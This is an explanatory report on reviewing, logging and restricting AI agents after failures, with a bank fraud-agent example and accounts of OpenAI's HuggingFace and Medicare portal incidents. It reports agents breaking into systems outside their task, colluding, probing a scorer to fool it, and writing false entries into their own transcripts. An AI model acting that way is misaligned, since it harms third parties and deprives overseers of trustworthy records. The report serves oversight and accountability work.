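|---|---|---|
| Original deployment | 12 | 12 |
| Model: previous version | 11 | 11 |
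| Instructions: only analysts may close cases | 3 | 3 |
| Tool: search reports errors instead of returning nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Permission: agent can't close cases | 12 | 0 |
| Data: duplicate transactions removed | 13 | 13 |

The clearer instruction cut the number of attempts from 12 to 3. If it had made no real difference, a gap at least that large would appear only about 2% of the time. Because the bank made several comparisons, it should still repeat this one with new runs. Chance could easily explain differences of one or two runs, like those for the model, tool and data.

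Removing the permission prevented every closure but did not change how often the agent tried to close the case. The bank should therefore correct both the vague instruction, which explains many of the attempts, and the excessive permission, which allowed an attempt to do harm.

Changing one part at a time can mislead reviewers when two parts interact. If the agent fails only when a new model meets a vague instruction, restoring the old model and clarifying the instruction will each look like a complete fix. If either of two faults is enough to cause the failure, correcting only one will appear to have no effect. Reviewers who suspect two parts should test all four combinations of their original and changed versions.

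In its own follow-up experiment, OpenAI gave models the surrounding software and standing instructions that customers' agents use. It found in preliminary tests that this could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. This is good evidence that the test set-up contributed to the incident. But because OpenAI changed the software and instructions together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

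OpenAI's other evidence comes from comparing tasks. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. But agents also used the message board more when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and agents tend to work longer on hard tasks. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to give agents the same amount of reasoning on solvable and unsolvable tasks.

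### The people who approved the work

If an analyst accepted the fraud agent's recommendation to close the alert, the analyst's decision is part of the failure. Reviewers need to know what the screen showed, how long the analyst had and how easy it was to disagree. An analyst who approved 60 recommendations in half an hour averaged 30 seconds on each, possibly because of staffing more than carelessness.

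The bank can test this step too, for example by giving the same alert to 20 other analysts and showing the agent's recommendation to only ten of them. If most analysts in both groups close the alert, the evidence on the screen was probably misleading. If only those who saw the recommendation close it, the agent probably influenced them. If almost all 20 send it for investigation, the reviewers have a reason to look more closely at the original analyst's decision.

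The inquiry should also cover earlier approvals, such as the decision to give the agent its credentials. The Hugging Face investigations are least complete on these approvals. OpenAI reports that on-call staff advised in June that the test did not have to stop, but it doesn't explain why they thought so. It also doesn't say who approved the restart in July or what they knew. OpenAI and the outside reviewers had also agreed that the reviewers would not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises OpenAI's report for including no reasoning by its employees and almost none of the models' own words. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

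### What the August reports found

OpenAI commissioned both investigations. Fortune (2026) reports that it asked METR and Redwood for theirs and limited the dates they could examine.

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Its own staff, with outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike | Two people from METR and one from Redwood |
| Scope | Security, training, response and repairs, from April 2026 | Seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour, from 26 June to 13 July |
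| Material | Its own systems, training records and staff | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine researchers |
| Agents' main aim | Find solutions to the test tasks | Learn how the automated scorer worked |
| Tampering with records | No observed attempt affected the logs that its graders or monitors see | False entries in about 7% of transcripts |

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning.

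The investigations agree that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another shared information and worked together, and that impossible tasks were an important reason they looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues add that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some refused particular actions, and one declined to take part at all, but such concerns rarely changed what agents did. Across all the transcripts, the reviewers found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did.

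This evidence changed the early explanation. In July, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the AI did not know it was hacking and was only completing a task. An organisation that chose a remedy then might have concluded that clearer boundaries would be enough.

OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents expected an automated scorer to check how they had reached an answer, so an answer alone would not help them, and that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. But OpenAI had not set up any such check.

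The two accounts overlap more than this suggests. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When an analysis agent had to pick one main motive for each, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The reviewers did not have time to check these labels, and they found the two motives hard to separate. The difference still matters for prevention, because better protection for answer files would not stop an agent that wants information about the scorer. Removing impossible tasks should reduce both motives.

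At least 96 transcripts contained entries that misrepresented what an agent had run or what result it got. All the cases the reviewers found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that no tampering attempt reached the logs its graders and monitors see. It may be referring to a different set of logs, but the two documents don't make this clear. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

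**Causes in training.** Only OpenAI examined how the behaviour arose. It found that a training run for the main model had sometimes rewarded the model for probing systems outside its task, and that such probing became more common as training went on. No outside reviewer has confirmed this. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that such investigations include tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the planned remedies address the cause. METR says this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first inquiry can provide basic facts sooner.

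Even within the narrower scope, the reviewers don't know why a large group of agents stopped at about the same time on 12 July, or whether those agents would eventually have fooled the scorer. They also had no access to the main model, so they couldn't use replays to find out how often it would behave this way again.

### The written finding and the owner's reply

In their written finding, reviewers should describe what happened, identify the deployment and give the evidence for each conclusion. They should also state how confident they are and which explanations they rejected. In the bank's example, they could say that the agent closed the case and had permission to do so, that the vague instruction probably increased the number of attempts, and that they don't know whether other alerts would produce the same behaviour.

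The owner should see a draft before anyone makes a final decision, because the owner may know that the test used the wrong version of a tool or that the agent received unusually hard cases. OpenAI's exchanges with Wijk and colleagues show how useful this can be. The reviewers warned in their second draft that they might have missed important events because their transcripts covered a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the reviewers' check, reached a similar result and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts. The reviewers then found the false entries, which their first search for deception had missed.

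After the owner has replied, a named person or body decides what happens to the agent. The owner should be able to appeal if they think a fact is wrong, the tests were unfair or the remedy doesn't fit the cause. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal. Any restriction should stay in force during the appeal, because otherwise an owner could keep a dangerous agent running just by objecting.

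### Should a review assign blame?

Software companies often hold a blameless post-mortem after an outage. In its handbook, Google asks participants to assume that everyone involved meant well and acted reasonably on the information they had, and to look for weaknesses in systems and procedures. An engineer who fears punishment may leave out the command that caused the outage, and the company can't prevent a repeat without knowing about it.

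The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires a focused professional practice evaluation of an individual clinician when the clinician receives permission to perform a new procedure or when there are doubts about the safety of their care. For a limited period, colleagues may read the clinician's records, observe treatment or speak to others involved, using criteria the hospital set in advance.

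A post-mortem is better suited to finding out why the fraud agent had permission to close cases. A focused review is better for deciding whether the agent can handle a particular type of alert, because it tests that one responsibility on a sample of real work. If the bank replaces the agent's model halfway through, it has to start the evaluation again.

Blaming the agent achieves little, so the argument is about whether to blame the people around it. The case for a blameless review is strong when many small decisions combined to cause a failure, because staff are then the best source of information about those decisions and may withhold it if they fear blame. Outside reviewers have a similar concern about losing the cooperation of the companies they investigate. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage AI developers from inviting reviewers in future affected some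 of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

The case for naming a responsible person is strongest when warnings came early and nothing changed. A finding that "the process failed" doesn't identify who had the power to stop the agent or who must now repair the process. Customers who lost money also need someone to take responsibility for the loss.

The bank can address much of both concerns by recording which role made each decision and what that person knew, and by naming one person to carry out each repair by a set date. A separate procedure can deal with recklessness or concealment. Staff may still withhold information if they expect the bank to use their statements against them in that procedure, so the bank should tell them beforehand which statements it will share.

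No company can promise that outsiders won't assign blame. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general describes the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court has yet to rule on these allegations, but employees who know that a lawsuit is possible may be cautious even in a review that their employer calls blameless.

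## What records and criteria make a review credible?

After the bank reviews its fraud agent, people who were not involved may need to check the verdict. A regulator may ask why the agent stayed in use, and a customer's lawyer may ask why the bank trusted it in the first place. By then the staff who handled the case may have left and the vendor may have replaced the model, so outsiders have to rely on the records to answer six questions.

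| Question | Record | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which configuration acted? | Versions of the model, software, instructions and tools, with dates | Compare them with the vendor's and the bank's release records |
| What was it allowed to do? | Lists of permitted and forbidden actions, and its credentials on that day | Compare the lists with what the credentials allowed |
| What did it do? | A log of every tool call and its result | Look for the same actions in the case system's own records |
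| Who approved it? | The approver's name, the time, and what was on the screen | See how long the approver took and how often they disagree with the agent |
| Which threshold applied? | The threshold, with the date on which the bank set it | Confirm that the date is earlier than the first result |
| Who decided? | A signed decision with reasons and any dissent | Confirm that this person had the authority and did not own the agent |

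A missing timestamp can make the other records ambiguous. For example, the log may show that the agent closed a case at 14:05 on the same afternoon that the bank removed its permission to close cases. If nobody recorded the time of removal, an outsider can't tell whether the agent used a permission it should never have had or got past a control that should have stopped it. Getting past the control is more serious, because other agents may rely on the same control.

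### Why thresholds come before the evidence

Suppose the bank requires an agent to make no more than one error in a sample of 100 alerts. An agent that errs on 3% of alerts has about a 19% chance of passing. If its owner can choose the best of four weekly samples to submit, the chance rises to 58%.

A manager who wants to remove an agent can exploit the same freedom. An agent with a true error rate of 1% fails this test about 26% of the time on a single sample, but has a 71% chance of failing at least one of four. Neither person has to be dishonest, because someone who has already seen the errors can usually find a reason why one week was unrepresentative.

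The bank must set the threshold, the sample, the definition of an error and how it will settle disputed cases before anyone sees a result. Hsu and colleagues want institutions to set their floors, the pass-or-fail conditions, before the test runs begin. The bank can prove when it made these decisions by leaving a copy of them with its internal auditors.

Initial thresholds are often guesses, and the bank may find that one was wrong. It can change the threshold if it records the old value, the new value and the reason, and applies the new value only to later evidence. If the old threshold has already triggered a review, that review should go ahead.

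### Protecting the logs

An agent that can write to its own log can add false entries to it, as some agents did in the Hugging Face incident. The agent's owner may also have a motive to alter the log, and often has more access than the agent does.

The surrounding software, not the model, should write the log. The log storage should allow new entries but block edits and deletions, and a team other than the agent owner's should run it. The agent's credentials should give it no access to the storage.

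The bank can make later changes detectable with hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. Each log entry gets a code calculated from the entry and the previous code:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 2,000, its code no longer matches. To hide the change, they have to recalculate every code from 500 to 2,000, which a person with full control of the storage can do. The bank can guard against this by sending the latest code to an outside auditor every night. A rewritten log would then end in a different code from the one the auditor holds. Someone could still alter today's entries before tonight's code goes out, so an agent that moves money needs its codes sent more often.

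Reviewers still have to compare a hashed log with other systems' records, because hashes can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it or that every action has an entry.

### What makes a reviewer independent?

US bank regulators have a standard called "effective challenge" for people who check conventional statistical models. Under the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies in April 2026, reviewers need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. The guidance doesn't cover AI agents, but the same three conditions make sense for people who review them.

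Few reviewers have expertise, independence and the authority to order repairs. METR and Redwood's reviewers had the expertise and came from outside OpenAI, but they could not order repairs. At the bank, an analyst who works with the fraud agent every day knows its mistakes well, but may report to the agent's owner. An internal auditor is more independent but may not know how to test an agent's instructions. The two could work together, with the auditor responsible for the finding and the analyst explaining the cases.

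According to the Federal Reserve, the quality of validation depends more on how rigorous and effective the review is than on the organisation chart. This is reasonable for a small bank that can't afford a separate department, but outsiders can see reporting lines more easily than rigour. Reviewers should therefore record the questions they asked, the answers they rejected and the changes that followed. If a reviewer has approved 40 agents without asking for a single change, an outsider has reason to re-examine some of those approvals.

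### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues propose a standard document that would hold most of these records for one deployment. Their Agent Reliability Profile, developed at the non-profit MLCommons, centres on what they call a bounded claim. This is a statement that an agent works reliably within a specified set of conditions, which they write as

*S* = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

*T* is the autonomy tier, which grades how much the agent does without human approval. *O* is the operational design domain, which covers the type of work, the data, the customers and the jurisdiction. *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and *C* is the set of controls around the agent. The full Profile adds the evidence and its sources, the floors, the conditions under which the claim stays valid, and the issuers' signatures.

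The claim is useful because evidence can disprove each part of it. An outsider who reads only that an agent is "95% reliable" doesn't know what to test. The table lists the main entries for the paper's anti-money-laundering agent, with examples of evidence that would disprove them.

| Part of the Profile | Entry for the alert-triage agent | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Works through an alert and recommends an outcome, which an analyst must approve | Approval logs show that analysts accept recommendations without reading them |
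| Domain | Retail alerts about splitting transactions or moving funds rapidly | The agent carries on with an alert about sanctions evasion |
| Permitted actions | Read, analyse, draft and recommend | Its credentials also let it close cases |
| Controls | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data, and a record that preserves the evidence | The record leaves out some of the agent's searches |
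| Floors | No attempt at a prohibited decision, filing or customer contact; no invented facts; recognises cases outside its domain often enough; handles customer data as verified | The agent fails any one of these conditions |
| Out of scope | Terrorist financing, trade-based laundering, complex shell companies, other jurisdictions and looser controls | Not applicable, since the Profile makes no claim about these |
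| Validity | One month, or until a material change if that comes sooner | Not applicable, since the claim simply lapses |

The Profile also records the source of each important entry, so readers can tell whether it has been tested. The source can be a measurement, the system's configuration, a document or a statement from the owner, and the field can also show that there is no evidence. For example, the bank might first copy the entry "read-only access to customer data" from its access policy, so the source is a document. If someone then inspects the credential and finds that it also has write permission, the Profile shows a conflict. After the bank corrects the credential, testers have the agent try to change a dummy customer record. The system blocks the change, and the source becomes a measurement.

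The example does not specify how often the agent must recognise cases outside its domain, so the bank would have to choose a figure. Suppose it chooses 95%. If testers give the agent 20 such cases and it recognises them all, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The agent would have to recognise 59 out of 59 to show with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement.

**Validity.** A Profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it earlier. The usual ones are:

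- work in a new domain or a more consequential class of action
- the removal of a critical control
- a new owner
- new ways of delegating work to other agents
- a change to the model or its surrounding software that could affect the tested behaviour

Other changes require only partial retesting, and some have no effect on the claim. As an alternative, Hsu and colleagues suggest that every Profile lapse after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it on fresh evidence. This would catch changes that nobody noticed or reported.

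A one-month validity period causes a problem when results arrive late. If customers took two months to report a theft, the fraud agent's Profile would expire before the bank knew whether that month's decisions were right. The bank could renew the Profile using evidence from an earlier period, but only if the deployment had not changed since then.

**Three levels of assurance.** The form of a Profile stays the same at each level, but the evidence behind it becomes stronger.

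| Level | How the bank obtains it | What the bank can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asserted | Compiles its documents and settings, which a named owner signs, without running the agent | This is what the bank believes it has deployed |
| 2. Validated | Tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the tested conditions |
| 3. Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests | Someone other than the bank got this result |

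A Profile can have different evidence levels for autonomy, domain, actions and controls, but its headline level is the lowest of the four. If an assessor has verified the actions and controls (level 3), the bank itself has tested the domain (level 2), and only the owner's word supports the autonomy tier (level 1), the headline level is 1. This rule stops a bank from reporting only the level of its best evidence.

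A separate benchmark label means an assessor has tested the agent in an environment shared by several institutions, using hidden cases that change over time. Banks can use the result to compare agents, but it adds little evidence about how an agent behaves in any one bank's systems.

The Profile is a proposal, and Hsu and colleagues report no results from real deployments. They plan to find out whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words, and whether testing reveals surprises, such as a control that is documented but not in place. They would reconsider the scheme if basic Profiles proved expensive to produce or did not help anyone make a decision. They have not yet decided who qualifies as an independent assessor, how to handle conflicts of interest, or whether the assessor examines the evidence at the bank or receives copies.

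The researchers give no cost figures, but monthly renewal could take considerable staff time. If each renewal took four hours, a bank with 100 agents would spend 4,800 hours a year, the equivalent of nearly three full-time jobs. The researchers expect software to compile most of a Level 1 Profile, and they recommend independent testing mainly for riskier agents. A small bank could reasonably start with the agents that can affect customers' money.

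### Why dates matter: the Medicare portal case

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an agent by asking it to research public spending on medicines. Australia's medical statistics portal blocked its access to some of the data, and the agent broke in. The portal belongs to the agency Services Australia and holds statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

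| Date in eastern Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
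| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The breach becomes public | 97 |

The full timeline shows three separate delays in the three months between the break-in and the announcement. Someone who knew only those two dates might blame OpenAI for all three months. Neither organisation noticed the intrusion for nearly eight weeks. OpenAI then took four weeks to report it, which the company attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It was another nine days before the news reached the prime minister's office, partly because OpenAI had written to a mailbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day. Better monitoring would address the first delay, a reporting deadline the second, and a direct contact the third.

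Logs from two organisations need a common time standard, or reviewers may put events in the wrong order. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, published in September, dates the break-in to 18 June, while the later timeline gives 19 June. Both are right, because 4am on 19 June in eastern Australia was still 18 June in Universal Time.

OpenAI found the intrusion while searching records of billions of agent runs. If it had deleted those records after 30 days, it would have found nothing. The other half of the evidence was on the Australian government's servers, so neither side could establish the whole sequence alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar difficulty in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. When agents from different organisations interact, some failures are beyond any single organisation's controls.

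The record of what the agent did matters as much as the dates. In its public statement, OpenAI said that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Its email to Services Australia said that the agent had also found a way to run commands on the government server, had read parts of program files and settings, and had created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything. A reviewer with only the public statement might have classed the incident as unauthorised reading, and missed that the agent had also run commands and created a file.

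On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review into the incident. It published the recommendations but not the review's findings, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a post on the Bot Mutiny blog, which cites the Guardian. Outsiders therefore can't check how the review established what happened, or why the government's own systems missed the intrusion.

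CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when a model goes rogue. But the recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that it creates no duty and sets no start date. The government has said it wants to pass legislation in early 2027. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

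OpenAI says it now monitors its agents live during tests. Its chief strategy officer told an Australian parliamentary committee that this had let it notify New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours, as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports. That would be much faster than the 83 days in the Medicare case, though it is the company's own account of one incident.

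### What the law requires and what is voluntary

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed binding duties on these matters. They apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some uses in employment, credit and essential services. The Act distinguishes between providers, which develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use a system in their work. A bank that builds and uses its own agent can be both a provider and a deployer.

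| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |
| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and inform deployers |
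| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | If use may create a risk as the Act defines it, suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release |
| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it |

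Under Article 73, a provider has at most ten days to report a death, and two days to report a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The bank's rule of copying the fraud agent's configuration before repairing the agent also preserves evidence of what went wrong.

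The main duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter but also concern high-risk systems, so they probably have little practical effect before those dates.

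Many agents will remain outside these duties even then. The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but exempts detecting financial fraud. The bank's lending agent would therefore probably be covered, while its fraud agent would not, unless the bank also used it for a listed purpose. The Act would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare incident either, since the agent was in an internal test and the known harm was minor.

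The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), published by the US standards institute NIST, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations assign clear responsibility and set up mechanisms for replacing, disengaging or deactivating an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. It also recommends procedures for decommissioning a system safely. It sets no numerical threshold for deactivation, so an organisation can follow the framework without having any rule that requires it to switch off an agent.

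SR 26-2, the guidance for US banks, is also voluntary, and the Federal Reserve says supervisors will not criticise a bank for non-compliance alone. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these systems are new and changing quickly. Banks have to decide on suitable controls for them through their general risk management.

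The exclusion can mean that the guidance covers only part of a process. If a statistical model produces the bank's fraud alerts, the guidance covers that model but not the agent that reads the alerts and recommends closing them. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion gives banks flexibility, but argue that it also leaves them unsure what supervisors expect. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies planned to ask for public comment on AI models, including agents, which could be a first step towards guidance that covers them.

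### Can people game the criteria?

An owner who knows which figures a review will use to judge an agent can improve those figures without improving the agent. Suppose a fraud agent makes 300 errors on 10,000 alerts, a rate of 3%. Its owner then redefines its domain to exclude the 2,000 hardest alerts, which account for 220 of the errors. The rate falls to 80 in 8,000, or 1%, although the agent has not changed.

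Having analysts handle the alerts that the agent gets wrong could be a sensible change, but it becomes misleading if the bank reports only the agent's lower error rate. The agent's record should show its error rate, the share of all alerts it handles, and the date that share changed.

Hsu and colleagues accept that banks and vendors have reasons to describe their agents favourably, so they propose to classify agents by evidence and treat claims without evidence as unproven. They acknowledge that only pilots can show whether this is enough. They also list an open research problem: an agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. A bank can look for this by comparing the agent's attempts at forbidden actions in tests with those in its live logs.

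Setting thresholds in advance makes some gaming easier, because the owner knows the target. The bank can reduce the problem by publishing the threshold but keeping the test cases secret and changing them regularly. Setting the threshold after the results arrive would be worse, because the owner could argue for whatever standard the agent had just met.

### Keeping logs without keeping everything

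A full log of the fraud agent's work would contain the transaction histories of thousands of customers, most of whom did nothing wrong. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which is already binding, requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act's requirement to keep logs for at least six months does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. Keeping a second copy of every customer's data also gives thieves another target.

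The bank can avoid much of this conflict by separating the record of an action from the data involved. The log would hold the time, the tool, the case number, the action and a hash of the data that the agent saw. The data would stay in a more restricted store with its own deletion date. Someone could easily recover an account number from its hash by hashing every possible number, so the software should add a long random value before it calculates the hash. When the bank deletes the data and the random value, the chain of codes in the log still works, but the remaining hash reveals practically nothing about the customer.

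Reviewers can't replay a case once the data that the agent saw has been deleted. The bank therefore has to keep that data long enough to discover most failures, and suspend deletion for any case under review. Thirty days would be too short for the Medicare intrusion, which went unnoticed for 54 days, or for a theft that a customer reports after two months.

Logs also contain information about staff. To show that analysts check the agent's recommendations, the bank has to record how long each analyst takes and how often they disagree with the agent. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use of such records. If analysts expect to be disciplined for fast approvals, they may leave each case open longer without reading it, and approval times would no longer indicate how carefully they work.

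## Which responsibilities should an agent lose, and who should take them over?

After a review, the bank may know which mistakes its fraud agent makes and perhaps why. It then has to decide how much of the agent's work to take away and who should do it instead. These decisions depend on each other. A bank with no spare analysts can't simply suspend an agent that works through 10,000 alerts a month, because the alerts keep arriving.

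### Restrictions from mildest to strongest

Suppose the bank had let its agent close routine alerts without an analyst, and the agent closed some that were about real thefts. The bank could respond in five ways.

| Restriction | Example | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Spending or volume limit | The agent closes only alerts under $200, and at most 300 a day | It makes the same mistakes on smaller or fewer cases |
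| Human approval | An analyst confirms each closure | Analysts may accept wrong closures |
| Removal of one kind of action | The agent recommends closure but has no permission to close | Its recommendations may still mislead analysts |
| Lower autonomy tier | An analyst asks the agent for one step at a time | A single step, such as a summary, may contain errors |
| Suspension | The agent does no work | Whoever takes over may make mistakes or fall behind |

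Which responsibilities an agent loses should depend on why it failed. If all the errors involve foreign-currency transfers, the bank can take those alerts away from the agent and leave it the rest. If the agent took a harmful action that its work never required, the bank should remove its permission to take that action. If reviewers can't explain the failure, or the agent got around a control, suspension is safer, because any narrower restriction relies on a guess about what the agent will do next.

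A limit on each action doesn't limit the total loss. For an agent that pays refunds, the most it can lose is

Loss = limit per refund × refunds per hour × hours until someone notices

At $500 per refund and 40 refunds an hour, an agent that goes wrong overnight could pay out $160,000 in eight hours. A $10,000 daily limit on total refunds would prevent this and stop the agent from splitting one large refund into several small ones. Hsu and colleagues include limits on value, volume and speed in their catalogue of controls. They also list the simpler option of giving the agent no tool for the action.

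New restrictions must also apply to tasks already under way. If the software checks permissions only when a task begins, an agent that started a long task at 14:00 may keep a permission that the bank removed at 14:05. Reid and colleagues say that a permission change during a task must interrupt the agents working on it.

### The five autonomy tiers

Hsu and colleagues define five autonomy tiers, adapted mainly from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. For each tier, they also specify who or what takes over when the agent cannot continue.

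| Tier | What the agent does | Who steps in | The fraud agent at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but takes no action | Not applicable, because a person does the task | Summarises a customer's history |
| T1 | Helps with single actions when a person asks | The person, at all times | Drafts one explanation on request |
| T2 | Carries out a task in several steps, with approval for every material action | The person, at all times | Works through an alert and waits for an analyst's decision |
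| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when a set warning sign appears | The person, when the agent asks | Closes routine alerts and passes on doubtful ones |
| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval | The software, by moving to a tested safe state | Closes or escalates every alert, and the bank finds out afterwards |

A deployment gets the label U, for "unprofiled", when its limits or fallback are unspecified. Hsu and colleagues treat this as a fault that the organisation must repair, unless it suspends the agent or formally accepts a high risk.

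A lower tier isn't always safer. At T3, safety depends on a person who may have had nothing to do for hours and must suddenly understand a difficult case. Hsu and colleagues cite research on automation and driving that found people become slow and inattentive when supervising a system that usually works. They conclude that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent with an unreliable human fallback. A bank that moves an agent from T4 to T3 after a failure could therefore increase the risk.

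The bank can test the fallback by timing how long an employee takes to gain control, as well as how long they take to respond. Suppose a payments agent requests help at 2am, and an employee responds within a minute but needs nine more to understand the problem. If the agent keeps releasing 40 payments an hour, it will release six or seven before the employee is in control. Hsu and colleagues also recommend measuring whether the agent requests help at the right moments and what information it passes on.

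### When approval is only nominal

Human approval restricts an agent only if reviewers sometimes refuse. Hsu and colleagues classify a deployment by what people do, so an agent counts as T3 if the logs show that reviewers accept its proposals by reflex, even if its settings require approval for every material action. A bank that moves such an agent from T3 to T2 in its settings adds an approval step but does little to restrict it.

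Approval times are the easiest evidence to collect. An analyst who takes eight seconds over every alert, whether it involves two transactions or 200, is probably not reading them. The bank can also record how often analysts edit or reject what the agent proposes. Suppose separate checks show that the agent is wrong in 3% of cases, and analysts reject 0.3% of its proposals. Even if every rejection is correct, the analysts are catching only a tenth of the errors by rejecting proposals. Without the separate checks, a low rejection rate would prove little, because analysts would also rarely reject the proposals of an accurate agent.

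Planted errors give more direct evidence. The bank inserts proposals it knows are wrong, and its software blocks any that an analyst approves. If analysts catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 45% and 74%. At a catch rate of 60%, about 120 of the 300 wrong proposals in 10,000 alerts would get through. At 10%, 270 would.

The bank should also find out why analysts miss errors. Reid and colleagues suggest giving some cases to people with plenty of time and comparing their results with those of reviewers under a normal workload. If analysts catch 90% of errors with enough time and 60% on an ordinary day, they know how to do the work but have too much of it. In that case, Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's workload. When the queue exceeds the cap, the organisation slows the agent, pauses less important agents or adds reviewers.

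Tests with planted errors can mislead if analysts learn to recognise the errors. Hsu and colleagues say it is not yet known which patterns in approval logs show careful review, or whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual real cases.

Reviewers can also wrongly dismiss a warning they have looked at. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how automated monitors flagged some of the company's training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns, as faulty. Human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. The bank could similarly require analysts to give a reason whenever they approve a proposal that another check has flagged.

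### Giving the work to people

Before the bank replaces a suspended agent with people, it has to calculate the workload. At six minutes each, 10,000 alerts take 1,000 hours a month. An employee has about 145 hours a month for casework after leave, training and meetings, so the bank needs about seven full-time staff. If analysts already spend a minute and a half checking each of the agent's recommendations, they cover 250 of those hours, and the bank needs about five more people.

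If the bank has only four analysts, they can handle 5,800 alerts a month and will leave 4,200 untouched. At one theft per 100 alerts, about 42 of those would be thefts if the analysts took alerts in order of arrival, so they should start with the largest or most suspicious transactions. But a bank in this position might do better to keep using the agent with a narrower restriction, such as a limit on the value of the alerts it can close.

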